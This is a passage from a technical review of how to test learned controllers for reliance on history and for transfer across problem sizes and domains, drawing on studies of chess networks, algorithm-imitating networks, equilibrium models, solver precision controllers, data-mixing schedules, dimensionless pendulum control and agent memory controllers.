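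They found the same split between varied and narrow training in the board game Othello. A model trained on synthetic games did well on both tests, while one trained on championship games did poorly. They also gave language models seating puzzles with three people, where different sets of clues can leave the same arrangements possible. GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle but scored 0.21 on compression. The best compression score in the results table was 0.53, for Qwen 1.5 110B (although they write that no model exceeded 40%). Those models are now several generations old, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones.

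### Chess positions after unusual games

The benchmark *CHESS-WORLD-MODEL* (Walker and Lyons, 2026) tests state tracking directly. Walker and Lyons trained networks on about ten million human games to read a list of moves and report the exact position after each one. The answer includes every piece, whose turn it is, castling rights and the move counters, and one mistake makes it wrong. The test games were either new human games or games of random legal moves, which lead to positions that people rarely reach.

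They compared a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, with three recurrent designs. At the largest size, around 40 million parameters, all four got 99.95% to 99.99% of positions right in human games. In random games of the same length, they got 96.6% to 99.0% right, and every network made mistakes more than 15 times as often as in human games. In full-length random games, which run longer than human ones, the best network got about 80% right. One recurrent network, Gated DeltaNet, fell from 98.7% in the shortened random games to 61.2% in the full-length ones, so most of its errors came from the extra length rather than from the random moves themselves.

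The benchmark shows that a model can be accurate on ordinary histories and still make errors on unusual ones. It doesn't isolate history dependence in the sense of $D$, because the random games reach different positions as well as taking different paths. An evaluator could come closer to isolating it by reordering a game's moves so that the game ends in the same position, which chess players call a transposition.

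Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) ran a small test of fixed positions with changed histories on Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess program whose network originally received past boards along with the current one. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, they wanted to change single pieces on the board to study how the network plans ahead, but a matching history for each altered board would have been hard to make. They therefore tried replacing the history with zeros, copies of the current board, or an invented sequence of legal but meaningless positions.

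The network's output hardly changed in most positions but changed a lot in some, for reasons that Jenner and colleagues could not identify. They give no figures for how often this happened. The rule on repeated positions could explain some of the large changes. A player can claim a draw when a position occurs for the third time, so past boards are occasionally part of the state, and filling the record with copies of the current board may falsely indicate a repetition.

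Jenner and colleagues then trained the network further so that it behaved the same with or without a history. The new version was as strong as the original on their chess puzzles and in games between the two. The original network depended on history in some positions, but this gave it no measurable advantage.

### Replaying actions without looking

The converse test keeps the actions fixed and lets the situation vary. The evaluator records the actions from a successful run and replays them in a new run, ignoring new observations. If the score stays the same, the task can be solved from those starting conditions without reacting to anything.

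A memorised sequence of moves can pass this test in a deterministic Atari game. To make such sequences fail, researchers later introduced "sticky actions", in which the emulator ignores the agent's new choice with a fixed probability, usually 25%, and repeats the previous action. A list of ten actions, each different from the one before, then runs as planned $0.75^{10}$, or about 6%, of the time. Sticky actions also make the last action part of the state, because it affects what happens next, so an agent that remembers it is using relevant information.

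In *Privileged observations enable rapid and reliable policy discovery*, Terpin and D'Andrea (2025) trained an agent to rotate a cylinder in a small water channel to either raise or lower the drag on it. The water behind the cylinder moves chaotically, and the agent received detailed measurements of the flow as it learned. The trained agent raised drag by 25.5% and lowered it by 32.4%. The researchers then replayed each recording of its rotations five times, without feedback from the flow. The replays did nearly as well, raising drag by 23.2% and lowering it by 32.1%.

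Agents still needed the flow measurements to learn to raise drag. Agents trained without them learned to lower drag by 31.4%, but did not learn to raise it substantially in any of ten training runs. Terpin and D'Andrea suggest that this is because the cylinder's movements usually reduce drag at first, even when they later increase it. An agent can therefore need information to discover a behaviour that it could later carry out without that information.

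A successful replay is stronger evidence about the task than about the controller. Controller A in the corridor always reads the distance to the end, yet a recording of its moves (right four times, then up) works perfectly from cell 0. From cell 3, with only two moves allowed, the recording fails and A succeeds. If a controller succeeds where its own recorded actions fail, under the same range of conditions, it must be responding to something that differs between runs.

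In the water channel, the conditions favoured the recordings. The researchers waited 60 seconds before each run to let the flow settle, and they scored the average drag over a full minute. Turning the cylinder back and forth at a suitable fixed rhythm raised drag by 26.6% and lowered it by 29.7%, so the task was already known to be possible without feedback. Terpin and D'Andrea caution that similar averages do not show that the agent ignored its observations while acting. To test whether it used them, an evaluator could disturb the flow partway through a run and compare how the agent and the recording perform.

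## Larger problems: when forgetting the history helps

A learned controller with a memory can fail on larger problems, much as a recording of successful moves fails when a problem needs more moves than it contains. In column addition, the rule for each column is the same however long the numbers are: add the two digits and the carry, write down a digit, and pass on the new carry. But a recurrent network that learns this rule from ten-digit sums also passes hidden values from one column to the next. If one of those values goes up by 0.1 per column, it never exceeds 1 in training but reaches 5 in a fifty-digit sum. The network was never trained with a value of 5, so it may mishandle the column even though the column itself is ordinary. It may also have learned to use that value to decide when to stop, as controller B used its count in the corridor.

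A lower score on larger problems doesn't prove that the controller's memory is at fault, because the chance of a mistake grows with the number of steps. A controller that gets each step right 99.9% of the time, and can't recover from a mistake, finishes 98% of 16-step problems, 94% of 64-step problems and only 37% of 1,000-step problems. To test the memory, an evaluator can rebuild a state from late in a long run and clear the memory. If the memory was causing errors, the controller should then do better, provided that the rebuilt state includes the carry.

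### Clearing the memory at every call

Some controllers have the clearing built in. *Making Neural Programming Architectures Generalize via Recursion* (Cai, Shin and Song, 2017) uses the Neural Programmer-Interpreter, a recurrent network that learns to run small programs from step-by-step examples. At each step, the network reads a few cells of a scratch pad and then changes the pad, calls another program or ends the current one. When it calls a program, the system stores the network's hidden values and sets them to zero, then restores the stored values when the called program ends.

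In the original examples for addition, a program named ADD ran a loop that called one program to add the current column and another to move one column to the left, until no digits were left. Each of these smaller programs started with a clean memory, but ADD ran for the whole sum, so its hidden values built up over all the columns. Cai and colleagues rewrote the examples so that ADD handles one column and then calls itself. The new call starts with a clean memory, and the scratch pad holds everything it needs, including the carry.

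The fresh start makes it possible to check the program for numbers of every length. One call to ADD processes a column, moves left and reads the next column before it calls itself. The first column has 200 combinations of two digits and a carry. The next has 100 combinations of two digits, and its carry follows from the first column. So there are about 20,000 possible situations within a call, plus those in which a number runs out. If the network responds correctly in all of them, it can add numbers of any length. Without the fresh start, an evaluator would have to test around $10^{20}$ pairs of ten-digit numbers, and the results still wouldn't show whether the network can add eleven-digit numbers.

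Cai and colleagues say that, in general, a program must behave correctly in the base cases, where it finishes without calling itself, and must correctly apply the rules that reduce every other problem towards a base case. They report that their recursive programs for addition, bubble sort, topological sort and quicksort solved all valid inputs after training on very few examples.

Their bubble-sort example shows that every loop needs fresh starts. In one version, only the outermost program calls itself, once per pass through the list. But each pass over a list of $n$ numbers makes $n-1$ comparisons inside a single call, so the memory still lasts longer for longer lists. In the fully recursive version, the programs that compare numbers and move back to the start of the list also call themselves. The network still needs a signal to stop, so a counter outside it goes up after each pass, and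 the network receives only whether the count has reached the length of the list. This makes the length part of the state, in a form that is the same for every size.

The guarantee depends on training examples that show the network how to divide the problem, and the proof requires the number of possible situations to be small. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that some problems, such as certain kinds of motor control, may have an extremely large or infinite number of base cases.

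### Networks that imitate algorithms

The CLRS-30 benchmark tests a less guided kind of learning, in which networks learn to imitate 30 textbook algorithms step by step. The training data include each algorithm's intermediate states, known as hints. At test time, the network predicts the next state, receives that prediction as input, and repeats.

Networks for this benchmark usually receive more than the current state. If $x_t$ is the encoded state at step $t$ and $h_{t-1}$ is the network's internal result from the step before, the usual design computes

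$$h_t=f(x_t,h_{t-1}).$$

*On the Markov Property of Neural Algorithmic Reasoning* (Bohde, Liu and colleagues, 2024) argues that the network should not use its previous hidden state, $h_{t-1}$, because the hints in CLRS-30 contain the algorithm's entire state, which makes the algorithm Markov. The paper's network, ForgetNet, computes $h_t=f(x_t)$.

The models were trained on problems with at most 16 nodes (items in a list or points in a graph) and tested mostly on problems with 64. The table gives micro-F1 scores, which measure how much of the output is right, as percentages averaged over ten training runs. G-ForgetNet is a later version that can use some history.

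| Task | With history | ForgetNet | G-ForgetNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth-first search | 30.3 | 97.1 | 74.3 |
| Insertion sort | 70.6 | 95.2 | 98.4 |
| Bubble sort | 61.9 | 75.1 | 83.2 |
| Floyd–Warshall (shortest paths) | 53.0 | 38.1 | 56.3 |
| Naive string matching | 80.3 | 62.2 | 97.0 |
| Quickselect | 1.5 | 1.6 | 6.3 |
| Average of all 30 | 73 | 79 | 83 |

ForgetNet did better than the network with history on 23 of the 30 tasks. However, one task, depth-first search, accounts for about 40% of the total gain. The average improvement on the other 29 tasks is about three points.

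ForgetNet did worse on seven tasks, although its inputs contain the full state on those tasks too. Bohde and colleagues attribute this to the training process. Early in training, the network's predicted states are mostly wrong, so it has to learn each step from a bad version of the previous one, and the errors compound. In the usual design, the learning signal can also travel back through $h_{t-1}$, avoiding these bad predictions.

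G-ForgetNet keeps this other way open while the network needs it. It multiplies each value in $h_{t-1}$ by a gate between 0 and 1,

$$g_t=\sigma\big(\mathrm{MLP}(x_t,h_{t-1})\big),$$

where MLP is a small network and $\sigma$ squeezes its output into that range. The training loss includes a penalty proportional to the size of the gates, which pushes them to close. G-ForgetNet beat the network with history on all 30 tasks and ForgetNet on 26. Its average was 82.9%, against 76.0% for the best earlier system. The exceptions matter, though: on depth-first search, it scored 23 points less than ForgetNet.

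On Floyd–Warshall, the amount of history that passed the gates fell almost to zero during training. The penalty is partly meant to cause this drop, so the drop doesn't prove that the history was useless. Without the penalty, the amount also fell, but not to zero, and the scores were lower. Bohde and colleagues measured the gates on validation problems with 16 nodes. A gate that closes at that size could open at 64 nodes, where its inputs may differ from those in training.

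Even without the history, ForgetNet can still fail by applying the right rule to a wrong state, because its predicted state is its only link between steps. An evaluator could test for this by giving it the true state from late in a 64-node run. If it then predicts the next step correctly, accumulated errors are the likely cause of its failures. If it doesn't, it has not learned a local rule that works at that size.

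Later work supports the case against carried history but also shows that removing it is not enough. *Fitting Every Hint Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a failure it calls a flood, in which a network's carried state fits small graphs but goes wrong on large ones, and presents this as a mechanism for the argument behind ForgetNet. It also describes a 2025 system by Rodionov and Prokhorenkova that trains each step on the correct state, so errors in one step don't disturb learning in the next. *Richer Representations for Neural Algorithmic Reasoning via Auxiliary Reconstruction* (2026) trains the encoder, the part that produces $x_t$, to keep the essential information about the current state, and reports consistent gains on CLRS-30. A network that receives the full state can evidently still lose part of it. *FloydNet* (2026) still used the original 82.9% as a point of comparison, and extended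 its own size tests to problems with 256 nodes.

### The same answer from different starting values

Another way to deal with memory is to keep it but make its starting value irrelevant. *Path Independent Equilibrium Models Can Better Exploit Test-Time Computation* (Anil, Pokle and colleagues, 2022) studies networks that repeatedly apply the same calculation to their hidden values, with the whole problem as input each time. Such a network can take more steps on a harder problem. It is path-independent if its eventual behavior on a given problem does not depend on its starting hidden values.

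Here are two very simple networks with input $x$ and hidden value $z$:

$$z_{t+1}=\tfrac12(z_t+x)\qquad\text{and}\qquad z_{t+1}=z_t+\tfrac{x}{10}.$$

Starting from zero, both networks reach $x$ after ten steps (the averaging network is off by 0.1%). After twenty steps, the averaging network is still at $x$, but the adding network has reached $2x$. If they start from another value, the averaging network halves that value's influence at every step, while the adding network keeps all of it. The adding network gives the right answer only when it starts from zero and runs for ten steps, as it was designed to.

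To measure path independence, Anil and colleagues introduced the asymptotic alignment score. For two problems $x_1$ and $x_2$, it works as follows:

1. Run the network on each problem from the usual starting value, normally zero. Call the final hidden values $z_1'$ and $z_2'$.
2. Swap them. Run the network on $x_1$ again, starting from $z_2'$, and on $x_2$, starting from $z_1'$. Call the new results $z_1''$ and $z_2''$.
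3. For each problem, calculate the cosine of the angle between the old and new results, which is 1 if they point in the same direction.
4. Take the average:

$$\mathrm{AA}=\tfrac12\left[\cos(z_1',z_1'')+\cos(z_2',z_2'')\right].$$

Suppose the problems are the vectors $x_1=(1,0)$ and $x_2=(0,1)$, and each run lasts ten steps. The averaging network scores almost exactly 1. The adding network ends both second runs at $(1,1)$, 45 degrees from each original answer, so it scores 0.71. In practice, the researchers used more than two problems at a time.

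A high score is not enough by itself, because a network that gives the same answer to every problem would score 1. The cosine also ignores length, so a change that only makes the hidden values larger doesn't affect the score.

The score's main test used two tasks. In one, the network reads a string of bits and reports, at each position, whether the number of ones so far is odd or even. In the other, it finds the shortest path through a maze. Training used 32-bit strings and 9 × 9 mazes. The researchers then searched for the most harmful starting values they could find on 64-bit strings and 13 × 13 mazes:

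| Network | Task | Alignment score | Accuracy | Score after the search | Accuracy after the search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path-dependent | maze | 0.32 | 87% | 0.09 | 0% |
| Path-independent | maze | 1.00 | 100% | 1.00 | 100% |
| Path-dependent | bit string | 0.62 | 67% | 0.18 | 0% |
| Path-independent | bit string | 0.99 | 100% | 0.99 | 100% |

A bad choice of starting memory reduces the path-dependent maze network's accuracy from 87% to zero. An ordinary size test would miss this dependence and show only the fairly good 87%. The search cannot rule out a harmful starting memory for the other networks, but it is a much harder test than swapping memories between ordinary problems.

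Across different depths and training methods, networks with higher alignment scores were more accurate, as long as they had enough steps. Path-dependent networks got worse when they ran for longer than in training. To check whether path independence was the cause, Anil and colleagues retrained 12 bit-string networks with changes meant to raise or lower it. Starting half of the training examples from random hidden values raised both alignment scores and accuracy, as did randomly varying the number of steps. Penalizing networks for reaching similar results from different starting values lowered both.

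These experiments are stronger evidence than the correlation, but random starts could help in more than one way, because they also expose the network to hidden values that would otherwise occur only in long runs. *Fitting Every Hint Is Not Enough* reports that in 2025 Buitrago Ruiz and Gu traced recurrent models' failures on long inputs to states like these, which the models had not reached during training.

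The hidden values do not need to settle on fixed numbers. In one maze network they ended up in a repeating cycle, and the network still solved more than 99.9% of the mazes. Some networks trained with only five steps did poorly when run for five steps but solved everything when run for much longer. Testing them for only five steps would have missed what they had learned.

For the bit strings, the score also helped predict whether an individual answer was right, so an evaluator could use it to flag doubtful answers to large problems when the correct answers are not available.

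Path independence suits these tasks because the network receives the whole problem as input at every step. In the T-Maze, by contrast, a controller that always lost the influence of its earlier memory would also lose the starting signal.

### From one small matrix to 47 larger ones

A controller with no memory can still fail on larger problems, as a test in scientific computing shows. In *EvoCG*, Zhai, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a controller for the conjugate gradient method, which solves large systems of linear equations by improving an approximate solution step by step. The controller sets the numerical precision of parts of each calculation. Lower precision is faster, but the rounding errors may make the method take more steps or never reach the required accuracy.

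At each step, the method computes a search direction, a list with one number for each unknown. The controller splits this list into segments of 64 numbers, scales each segment to a standard length and chooses 64-bit, 32-bit or 16-bit arithmetic for it. The same small network handles every segment, so a larger problem only adds segments. A system with 306 unknowns has five segments, and one with 10,000 has 157.

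Zhai and colleagues trained a controller on a single 306 × 306 matrix, which took less than 15 minutes. They then used it without retraining on 47 other matrices, all with more than 10,000 rows. It was faster than the same solver at full precision on 23 of them, with a geometric mean speed-up of 1.21 times. On another 15 it reached the required accuracy but saved no time, and on the remaining nine it failed to converge.

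Controllers trained separately for each matrix converged on all 47, with an average speed-up of 1.28 times. The 1.21 average covers only the 23 matrices where the transferred controller helped, so the two averages are not directly comparable. Among five examples Zhai and colleagues discuss in detail, the transferred controller took 97 steps on one matrix, compared with 103 for the controller trained on that matrix, and 176 on another, compared with 116.

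The network has no step count or memory that could cause the failures. They more likely occur because a scaled segment of the search direction leaves out something that matters. The solver's full state also includes the current solution and the remaining error, and its next step depends on the matrix too. Two segments can therefore match after scaling but tolerate different amounts of rounding. Zhai and colleagues attribute the limit to problem families, because they expect similar matrices to produce similar segments regardless of matrix size.

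Another of their tests fits this explanation. It kept the controllers trained for each matrix but added preconditioning, a standard way to speed up convergence, to the solver. All 47 runs still converged, with an average speed-up of 1.15 times. The controllers worked better with a changed solver on the matrix they were trained on than with the original solver on a new one.

Even so, the transferred controller was not especially fragile. It converged on 38 of the 47 matrices, while a hand-written rule that chose the precision from the raw size of the numbers converged on 27. A failure to converge is also easy to detect, so the user can go back to full precision or train a new controller.

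### When a recorded schedule transfers

So far, relying on history has mostly made transfer between problem sizes harder. In language-model training, however, a sequence of decisions recorded from a small system was useful to one about 170 times larger.

Choi, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *Small Models Scout Bottleneck Order for Large-Model Data Control*, wanted to train a model until it reached a target on each of several skills, using as little data as possible. They measured progress on a skill by dividing the model's initial error (its log loss) by its current error, so a score of 3 means that the error has fallen to a third. Before each round of training, their controller, LogFloor, calculates how far each skill $k$ is below its target. If this shortfall is $d_k$, the controller gives the skill a share of the next training data proportional to

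$$q_k\,e^{d_k/\eta},$$

where $q_k$ is a fixed starting share and $\eta$ sets how strongly the controller favours the weakest skills. (It then limits and smooths the shares.)

The researchers ran LogFloor on a model with 70 million parameters, recorded the shares it chose in each round, and used this record to train a model with 12 billion parameters. Copying the record round by round can fail because the two models learn at different speeds. The researchers therefore trained the larger model for three rounds with equal shares and looked for the stretch of the small model's training that most resembled those rounds. They then followed the recorded schedule from there, repeating its last entry if it ran out. They used the larger model's later scores to decide when to stop training, but not to change the schedule.

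On five simple reasoning skills, all eight 12-billion-parameter runs reached their targets. They used 39.4% less training data in total than runs with equal shares throughout, or 37.6% less after counting the small model's training. The average saving per run from the recorded schedule was 30.9%, with a wide 95% interval of 4.6% to 50.9%. Running LogFloor directly on the large model also saved 39.4%.

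Choi and colleagues then tested which part of the record mattered. They used one small model's schedule for five academic subjects, altered it in several ways and applied each version to the same eight large-model runs:

| Schedule | Runs that reached every target | Saving in total rounds | Average saving per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original order | 8 of 8 | 60.3% | 46.8% |
| Average shares throughout | 8 of 8 | 10.3% | −2.9% |
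| Reverse order | 8 of 8 | 6.0% | −13.6% |
| Shuffled order | 6 of 8 | not given | not given |
| Only the weakest subject in each round, in order | 8 of 8 | 25.0% | 27.9% |

The order clearly matters, since the average and reversed versions contain the same overall mixture. The size of the effect is less certain. The original order beat the average mixture in six of the eight runs, tied in one and lost in one. The researchers chose this small model's schedule before training any of the large models, so they could not have picked it for its results on them. Schedules from two other small-model runs also reached every target in their original order, but some of their altered versions did not, so the savings can't be compared for those schedules.

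Shihab, Afrin and Sharma (2026), in *Dynamic Proxy-Mixing*, transferred a controller instead of a record. They studied forgetting, in which a language model that learns several subjects in turn tends to get worse at the earlier ones. A common remedy is to mix old examples into the new training data. They call this replay, but it is unrelated to history replay in a test. Their system, ProxyMix, trains a controller on a small model to choose the mixture, then uses the controller unchanged on a larger model.

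The controller came from a model with 410 million parameters. Every 50 training steps, it receives the larger model's current error on each subject, measured relative to that subject's recent average and variation, and the latest trend. This lets it respond if the larger model starts to forget something at a different time from the small one. The table gives the average accuracy of the larger model, Llama 3 8B, which has eight billion parameters, after training on five sequences of subjects.

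| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random old examples, 10% of the data | 57.6 |
| Best existing method without target training | 63.5 |
| Transferred controller | 66.9 |
| Same, without trends | 64.8 |
| Same, with raw errors | 63.9 |
| Same, fixed at its average mixture | 63.2 |
| Controller trained on the large model | 68.1 |

The transferred controller came close to the one trained directly on the large model, and in total it required the equivalent of 2.4 ordinary training runs instead of 121. When it used raw errors, most of its advantage over existing methods disappeared. A raw error of 2 may be normal for a small model and alarming for a large one, while an error rising relative to its recent level means something similar for both.

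The transfer still depends on the two models having similar weaknesses. Shihab and colleagues checked whether small and large models forgot the same subjects most, and found rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.90. Agreement was weaker for medicine and law, where the small models knew too little to give useful signals. Large models can also have interactions between subjects, such as maths and programming, that small ones lack. If a controller has learned the wrong response to a state, reading the current state won't correct it.

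Neither group tested both methods on the same task, so we can't tell from their savings and accuracies which is better. The results do suggest that a record can be enough when the larger system goes through similar stages in a similar order and someone finds out which stage it has reached. When Choi and colleagues lined up the small and large models by relative progress, the two weakest skills were the same about 93% of the time. This held even for pairs of runs with different random seeds, so the order was not peculiar to one small model's run.

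Small mismatches must also do little harm. For LogFloor's shares before limits and smoothing, Choi and colleagues show that

$$\sum_k\left|w_k^{\text{small}}-w_k^{\text{large}}\right|\le\frac{1}{\eta}\max_k\left|d_k^{\text{small}}-d_k^{\text{large}}\right|,$$

where $w_k$ is the share of data for skill $k$. With $\eta=0.5$, for example, if no shortfall differs by more than 0.1, the shares differ by at most 0.2 in total. The large model would then get slightly too much practice in some skills and too little in others, which it can make up in later rounds. Sorting a list is different. The right swap depends on the exact numbers in the list, and a recording made with another list would swap the wrong ones, however well someone matched the stages.

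A recorded schedule should also fail if the larger model starts from an unusual point. For example, it may already have had a lot of extra maths training, so that its strengths match no stage in the small model's record. The three-round check would still pick the closest stage, and the schedule might then give the model maths data it doesn't need. A controller that keeps tracking the model's errors might detect this. Running both methods on the same set of such models would test the difference.

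## Other domains: what counts as the same state

A longer sum still has columns, so a controller that moves from short sums to long ones receives the same kinds of input. A different kind of task may have no columns, and none of its states is an exact copy of a state in the old task. An evaluator testing domain transfer therefore has to decide which variables in the two tasks correspond.

In the corridor, controller A goes right until the distance to the end is zero and then goes up. If it drove a delivery lorry, the "distance to the end" could be the kilometres to the depot or the number of parcels left, and "up" could mean parking. With kilometres, a lorry that passes the depot with half its parcels on board will park there, because the controller correctly applies its rule to the wrong number.

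In general, the evaluator has to write two translations. One, $\phi$, turns a state $s'$ of the new task into inputs that the controller $\pi$ can use. The other, $\psi$, turns the controller's choice into an action in the new task. The test then measures the combination

$$\pi'(s')=\psi\big(\pi(\phi(s'))\big),$$

and a failure can come from any of the three parts. This adds one more rival explanation to those that an evaluator must already rule out when rebuilding a state.

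### Pendulums without units

In physical control, the translation can be exact. The standard example is a pendulum with a motor at its pivot, which has to swing the pendulum up and keep it upright. (A longer pendulum is a change of size more than of domain, but it shows what an exact correspondence requires.) Girard (2023), in *Dimensionless Policies Based on the Buckingham π Theorem*, works through this case. For a pendulum of mass $m$ and length $l$ at an angle $\theta$ from upright, with gravity $g$ and motor torque $\tau$,

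$$ml^2\ddot\theta = mgl\sin\theta+\tau.$$

The largest torque that gravity can exert is $mgl$. It has the same units as the motor torque, so the ratio $\tau^*=\tau/(mgl)$ has no units. Angular speed is measured per second, and so is $\omega=\sqrt{g/l}$, because $g/l$ is in metres per second squared divided by metres. The ratio $\dot\theta/\omega$ therefore has no units either. If we divide the equation by $mgl$ and measure time in multiples of $1/\omega$, it becomes

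$$\theta''=\sin\theta+\tau^*.$$

The mass, length and gravity have all disappeared, so every pendulum of this kind follows the same equation.

The control problem also includes the motor's torque limit, $\tau_{\max}$, and the goal. Girard's controllers minimise the total of $q^2\theta^2+\tau^2$ over time, where $q$ sets how much a wrong angle matters compared with effort. Two pendulums pose the same problem if $\tau_{\max}/(mgl)$ and $q/(mgl)$ are the same for both. Here are four of his examples, with $g=10$:

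| Problem | Mass (kg) | Length (m) | Torque limit | $q$ | Limit / $mgl$ | $q$ / $mgl$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 1 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Twice as long | 1 | 2 | 10 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Twice as heavy | 2 | 1 | 10 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Basic pendulum, stronger motor, lower $q$ | 1 | 1 | 10 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.05 |

The top three rows describe the same problem with different pendulums. The bottom row describes a different problem, although its pendulum is the one in the top row.

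When the ratios match, a controller $f_a$ for one pendulum gives the right controller for another:

$$f_b(\theta,\dot\theta)=\frac{m_bg_bl_b}{m_ag_al_a}\;f_a\!\left(\theta,\frac{\omega_a}{\omega_b}\dot\theta\right).$$

Suppose the basic controller applies 4 newton metres at some angle and 3.16 radians per second. A pendulum twice as long needs 8 newton metres at the same angle and 2.24 radians per second. The formula changes only the controller's inputs and outputs, so it also works for a neural network whose inner workings nobody understands.

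Girard computed near-optimal controllers separately for nine problems in three matching groups. Within each group, the controllers were the same in unit-free form, apart from small numerical errors.

Exact matching is sometimes stricter than necessary. If the torque limit is more than about ten times $q$, the penalty on effort is large enough that the controller rarely reaches the limit, and only $q/(mgl)$ has to match. If the limit is less than about a tenth of $q$, the controller nearly always applies the maximum torque in one direction or the other, and only the ratio of the limit to $mgl$ has to match.

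### Where the scaling breaks

Two groups tested the idea on learned controllers in 2025. In *Improving Controller Generalization with Dimensionless Markov Decision Processes*, Charvet, Stein and Murray-Smith (2025) trained controllers on unit-free quantities from the start, using one pendulum and one cart with a pole. Both controllers worked over a wider range of masses and lengths than ordinary controllers did, although the ordinary pendulum controller already worked over a fairly wide range. A run counted as a success if the system was at rest at the end, even if it was away from the target.

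Their printed formula for angular speed multiplies by $\sqrt{g/l}$ instead of dividing by it, so the result still has units. This may only be a misprint, but if the experiments used the same formula, they tested a different translation from the one the theory supports, and that could have caused some of the remaining failures.

*Zero-Shot Policy Transfer in Reinforcement Learning using Buckingham’s Pi Theorem* (Pascoa, Lalonde and Girard, 2025) rescales existing controllers without retraining and compares each one with the original controller, used unchanged on the same new system. Testing both on the same system matters because a lower reward on a system that doesn't match the original system may only mean that the new problem is harder.

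The simulated pendulums had a tenth to ten times the original mass and length. Rescaling the controller did not reduce its performance when the ratios matched, and on the other pendulums, the rescaled controller worked well on many more of them than the unchanged controller did. Rescaling also helped on a real pendulum, with a controller trained only in simulation. Two of the real test set-ups matched the original, with a torque limit of about 0.41 times $mgl$ in all three.

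The hardest test used HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. Pascoa and colleagues varied its leg length and, separately, its body length. The rescaling used leg length as its unit, so it could not correct for a change in the body's proportions. When legs and body grew together, the rescaled controller did as well as on the original robot. When only the body changed, the robot's shape was new to the controller, and success was no longer guaranteed. The controller did better with long bodies than with short ones, which flip over more easily.

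Forgetting a variable can cause the same trouble. Girard's pendulum has no friction. If the pivot resists motion with a torque $b\dot\theta$, the ratio $b/(m\sqrt{gl^3})$ has to match too. With the same pivot, this ratio is 2.8 times smaller for the pendulum that is twice as long as the basic one. An evaluator who left friction out would think the two problems matched and might blame the controller for any loss.

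Real machines are hard to match exactly. Pascoa and colleagues describe earlier work in which engineers tuned a controller on a small vehicle and moved it to a simulated full-size one. The controller mostly worked but needed more tuning, probably because some properties of the small vehicle didn't match. The method also requires measuring the properties that change and knowing their units. *Direct transfer of optimized controllers to similar systems using dimensionless MPC* (2025) notes that control engineers have made little use of dimensional analysis.

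Girard limits the theory to controllers whose inputs and outputs are physical quantities, and gives chess as an example of what it excludes. Most tasks that language-model agents do are outside the theory for the same reason.

### A memory controller in new tasks

Without units to guide the translation, researchers have to rely on judgement. In *Memory as a Controlled Process*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a small controller that manages a language-model agent's memory. The agent stores records of earlier tasks, and at each step the controller can retrieve a few records or many, search again with a different query, insert a plan that worked before, tidy the store or do nothing.

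The controller is a table of values, not a neural network. It looks up a combination of eight features and uses the values stored for that combination to choose an action. Five features describe the task: the type of goal, how far the agent has got, whether it is stuck, how many objects it holds and how many places it has visited. The other three describe the memory: its size, whether it holds a suitable plan, and whether the controller is still in its first 15 tasks. After each task, the controller raises or lowers the values of the actions it took.

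Jiang and colleagues trained it in ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, and moved it to three other benchmarks. ScienceWorld consists of school science experiments in text form, the planning problems include stacking blocks, and GAIA consists of questions that require web searches and documents. The table gives the percentage of tasks the agent completed and, in brackets, the number of tasks the controller needed before its learning stabilized.

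| Memory control | ScienceWorld | Planning | GAIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 28.0 | 33.3 | 20.6 |
| Fixed retrieval settings | 34.0 | 33.3 | 21.2 |
| Transferred and frozen | 35.0 | 33.3 | 21.8 |
| Trained from scratch | 38.0 (34) | 35.0 (29) | 22.4 (41) |
| Transferred, then more learning | 39.0 (17) | 36.7 (15) | 23.0 (26) |
| Same, without the goal type | 40.0 (12) | 36.7 (11) | 23.0 (19) |

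The frozen controller hardly improved on fixed settings. It gained one task in 100 on ScienceWorld, one in 165 on GAIA and none on the planning problems. When it kept learning, it beat a controller trained from scratch by only about one task on each benchmark. (The planning scores fit a set of 60 tasks better than the 100 that the paper lists.) In a separate test with five repetitions, the ScienceWorld scores varied by two or three points, so these differences could easily be due to chance.

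The clearer benefit is speed, since the transferred controller needed roughly half to two-thirds as many tasks to settle. Even this is uncertain, because the paper doesn't define when learning has settled.

Removing the goal type cut learning time further, to about a third of the time needed from scratch on ScienceWorld. This is probably because the table treats each combination of features as a separate entry. What the controller learned about a stuck agent that is trying to heat food is stored under "heat", so it isn't used when the agent is trying to melt ice. Without the goal type, the two situations can share an entry. But Jiang and colleagues removed the goal type only from the version that kept learning, so we don't know whether the frozen controller would also have improved.

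The scratch-trained controller is also a check on the translation. It used the same eight features and outperformed fixed settings on all three benchmarks, by four points on ScienceWorld. If that gain is real, the features contain enough information to be useful there, and the frozen controller's weak result comes from its stored values or from entries it could not match.

GAIA is harder to interpret. A system that answers questions holds no objects and visits no rooms, so all five task features stayed constant in the original design. The controller encountered 312 combinations of feature values in the household game but only 11 on GAIA. Jiang and colleagues later filled the empty features with rough equivalents, such as open files for held objects and web addresses for places. The number of combinations rose to 88, and the score of a controller trained on GAIA rose from 22.4% to 23.6%, or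 about two more correct answers. The transfer test probably used the original features, because the controller trained from scratch in that test also scored 22.4%.

One habit did carry over to ScienceWorld. The controller searched again with a different query in 51% of stuck states in the household game and, when frozen, in 47% of those on ScienceWorld. But "stuck" means only that the agent has repeated its last action, so an agent that correctly waits twice for water to boil also counts as stuck. The feature may therefore mean different things in the two domains.

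A controller may transfer better if its inputs describe something that stays the same. In *When Should an Agent Refresh?*, Wang, Zhang and Liu (2026) trained a controller to save computation inside a language model. Each layer of the model uses only part of the earlier text, and can select that part anew or reuse another layer's selection. The controller sets how many of 36 layers make a new selection for the next stretch of text. Its inputs include the length of the text, the type of the latest tool output, whether that output contains an error report, and how uncertain the model is about its next words.

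The researchers trained this controller on code repair and used it unchanged on other tasks. Compared with the best fixed schedule of similar cost, it raised success from 22.5% to 24.7% on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, and by about four percentage points in each of three customer-service domains. The gain shrank, vanished or reversed in 13 of 50 combinations of model, text limit and benchmark. The controller manages the same model in every domain, so most of its inputs need no translation. That may be why it did better than the frozen memory controller, though the two studies differ in too many ways for a direct comparison.

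### One state in two views

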